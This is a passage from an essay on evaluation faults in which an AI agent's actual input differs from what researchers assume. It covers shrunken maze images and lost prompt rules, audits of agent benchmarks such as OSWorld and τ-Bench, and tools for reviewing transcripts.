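| Detectors of AI-generated images | List the file formats | JPEG for real images, a lossless format for generated ones |
| Clicks in the wrong place | Ask the model to click a known target | An error that grows with distance from the corner |
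| Visual puzzles | Ask the model to describe one image | Descriptions that don't match the image |
| Base model that scored 0% with one template | Repeat without the template | 38.2% |
| Rule lost in compaction | Search the new prompt for the rule | No rule |
| Secret word in a guessing game | Read the full prompt for a later turn | No secret word |

None of these checks requires training a new agent. However, we wrote the table with hindsight, and someone who already suspects a problem with the lasers knows which images to save. Nobody has reported how often the relevant objects are visible in the cheese maze or Keys and Chests, and counting this would show whether the doubts about those environments are justified.

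### Do researchers use such checks, and do they work?

No one seems to have surveyed how often alignment researchers inspect the agent view. The nearest evidence comes from audits of agent benchmarks, which cover a wider range of faults, including ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduced a checklist for benchmark builders. Applying it revealed that changes to websites had broken the scoring of OSWorld, a test of computer use, and lowered one agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. It was the grader, rather than the agent, that had lost information. There is little evidence about how many benchmark builders follow such a checklist.

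In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of them. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate, at 42.2% of 3,900 tasks, though about half of those problems concerned grading rather than what the model received.

These percentages are approximate because the auditor makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, it found 14 of the 21 problems the maintainers had independently fixed. Only 58% of its findings clearly matched one of those fixes, though some of the others were real problems the maintainers had missed.

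Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, where agents handle customer requests. Eight of the 25 involved errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, the average rate at which agents would succeed in all five of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of this increase comes from the method, since the researchers began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed. But they also checked the tasks by hand, and their results show how easily faults in a test can be mistaken for weakness in an agent.

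*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found a major bug in one harness by analysing its logs, but only after completing the evaluations, and had to remove the results. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that a single review is not enough, because later evidence can expose faults in already verified benchmarks.

Tools such as Docent, Inspect Scout and Apollo Revealer help researchers search large collections of transcripts, often by having a language model read them. Mohl and colleagues used this approach to find verified problems in widely used benchmarks. It worked worst for the category closest to lost input, tool failures such as missing software or inaccessible files. GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 74% of these failures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%, but only 16% of GPT-5.4's warnings were correct. The estimates are imprecise because human reviewers confirmed only ten such failures.

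Mohl and colleagues also note that these tools can't detect a problem that doesn't appear in the transcript. If the transcript contains the human view, an automated reader will make the same mistake as a person. Transcript review is therefore useful alongside saving the exact input, but can't replace it.

Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis is not yet standard because it takes time and money and there is too little accountability for skipping it. Time and money can reasonably explain why researchers skip it for runs with millions of tokens, but looking at five small images takes too little of either to justify not doing it.

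### Faults that remain, and repairs that change the task

An obscured signal can pass nearly every check on the input, as with the maze agents that relied on the green channel. In the repaired maze, the red line was in every image, a person could see it, and removing it changed the input. A positive control would also have passed, because another agent could learn to find red lines. A blind control might have shown that the line had no effect on these agents, but it would not have shown why. Changing the line's colour exposed the problem.

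Fixing the input can create other problems. In the repaired maze, agents no longer had to search a large area with dead ends, so the new experiment tested a somewhat different skill. Sharper images can also change what an agent learns, so a preference for lines in an agent trained on 128×128 images doesn't show that an agent trained on 64×64 images had the same preference.

The smallest repair is usually best. An experimenter could thicken the red line just enough to keep it visible when the image is shrunk, leave the rest of the maze unchanged, and report results for both versions. For text, it may be enough to mark where the text was cut. *TurnCost* reports that agents narrowed their next query 76.9% of the time when the marker came with guidance and 44.0% of the time when it did not, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

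Sometimes the experimenter can leave the input as it is and make a narrower claim. If the line is visible in only half of the levels, the other levels can still show how the agent searches when it cannot see its target, but they can't show whether it prefers a gem to a line.
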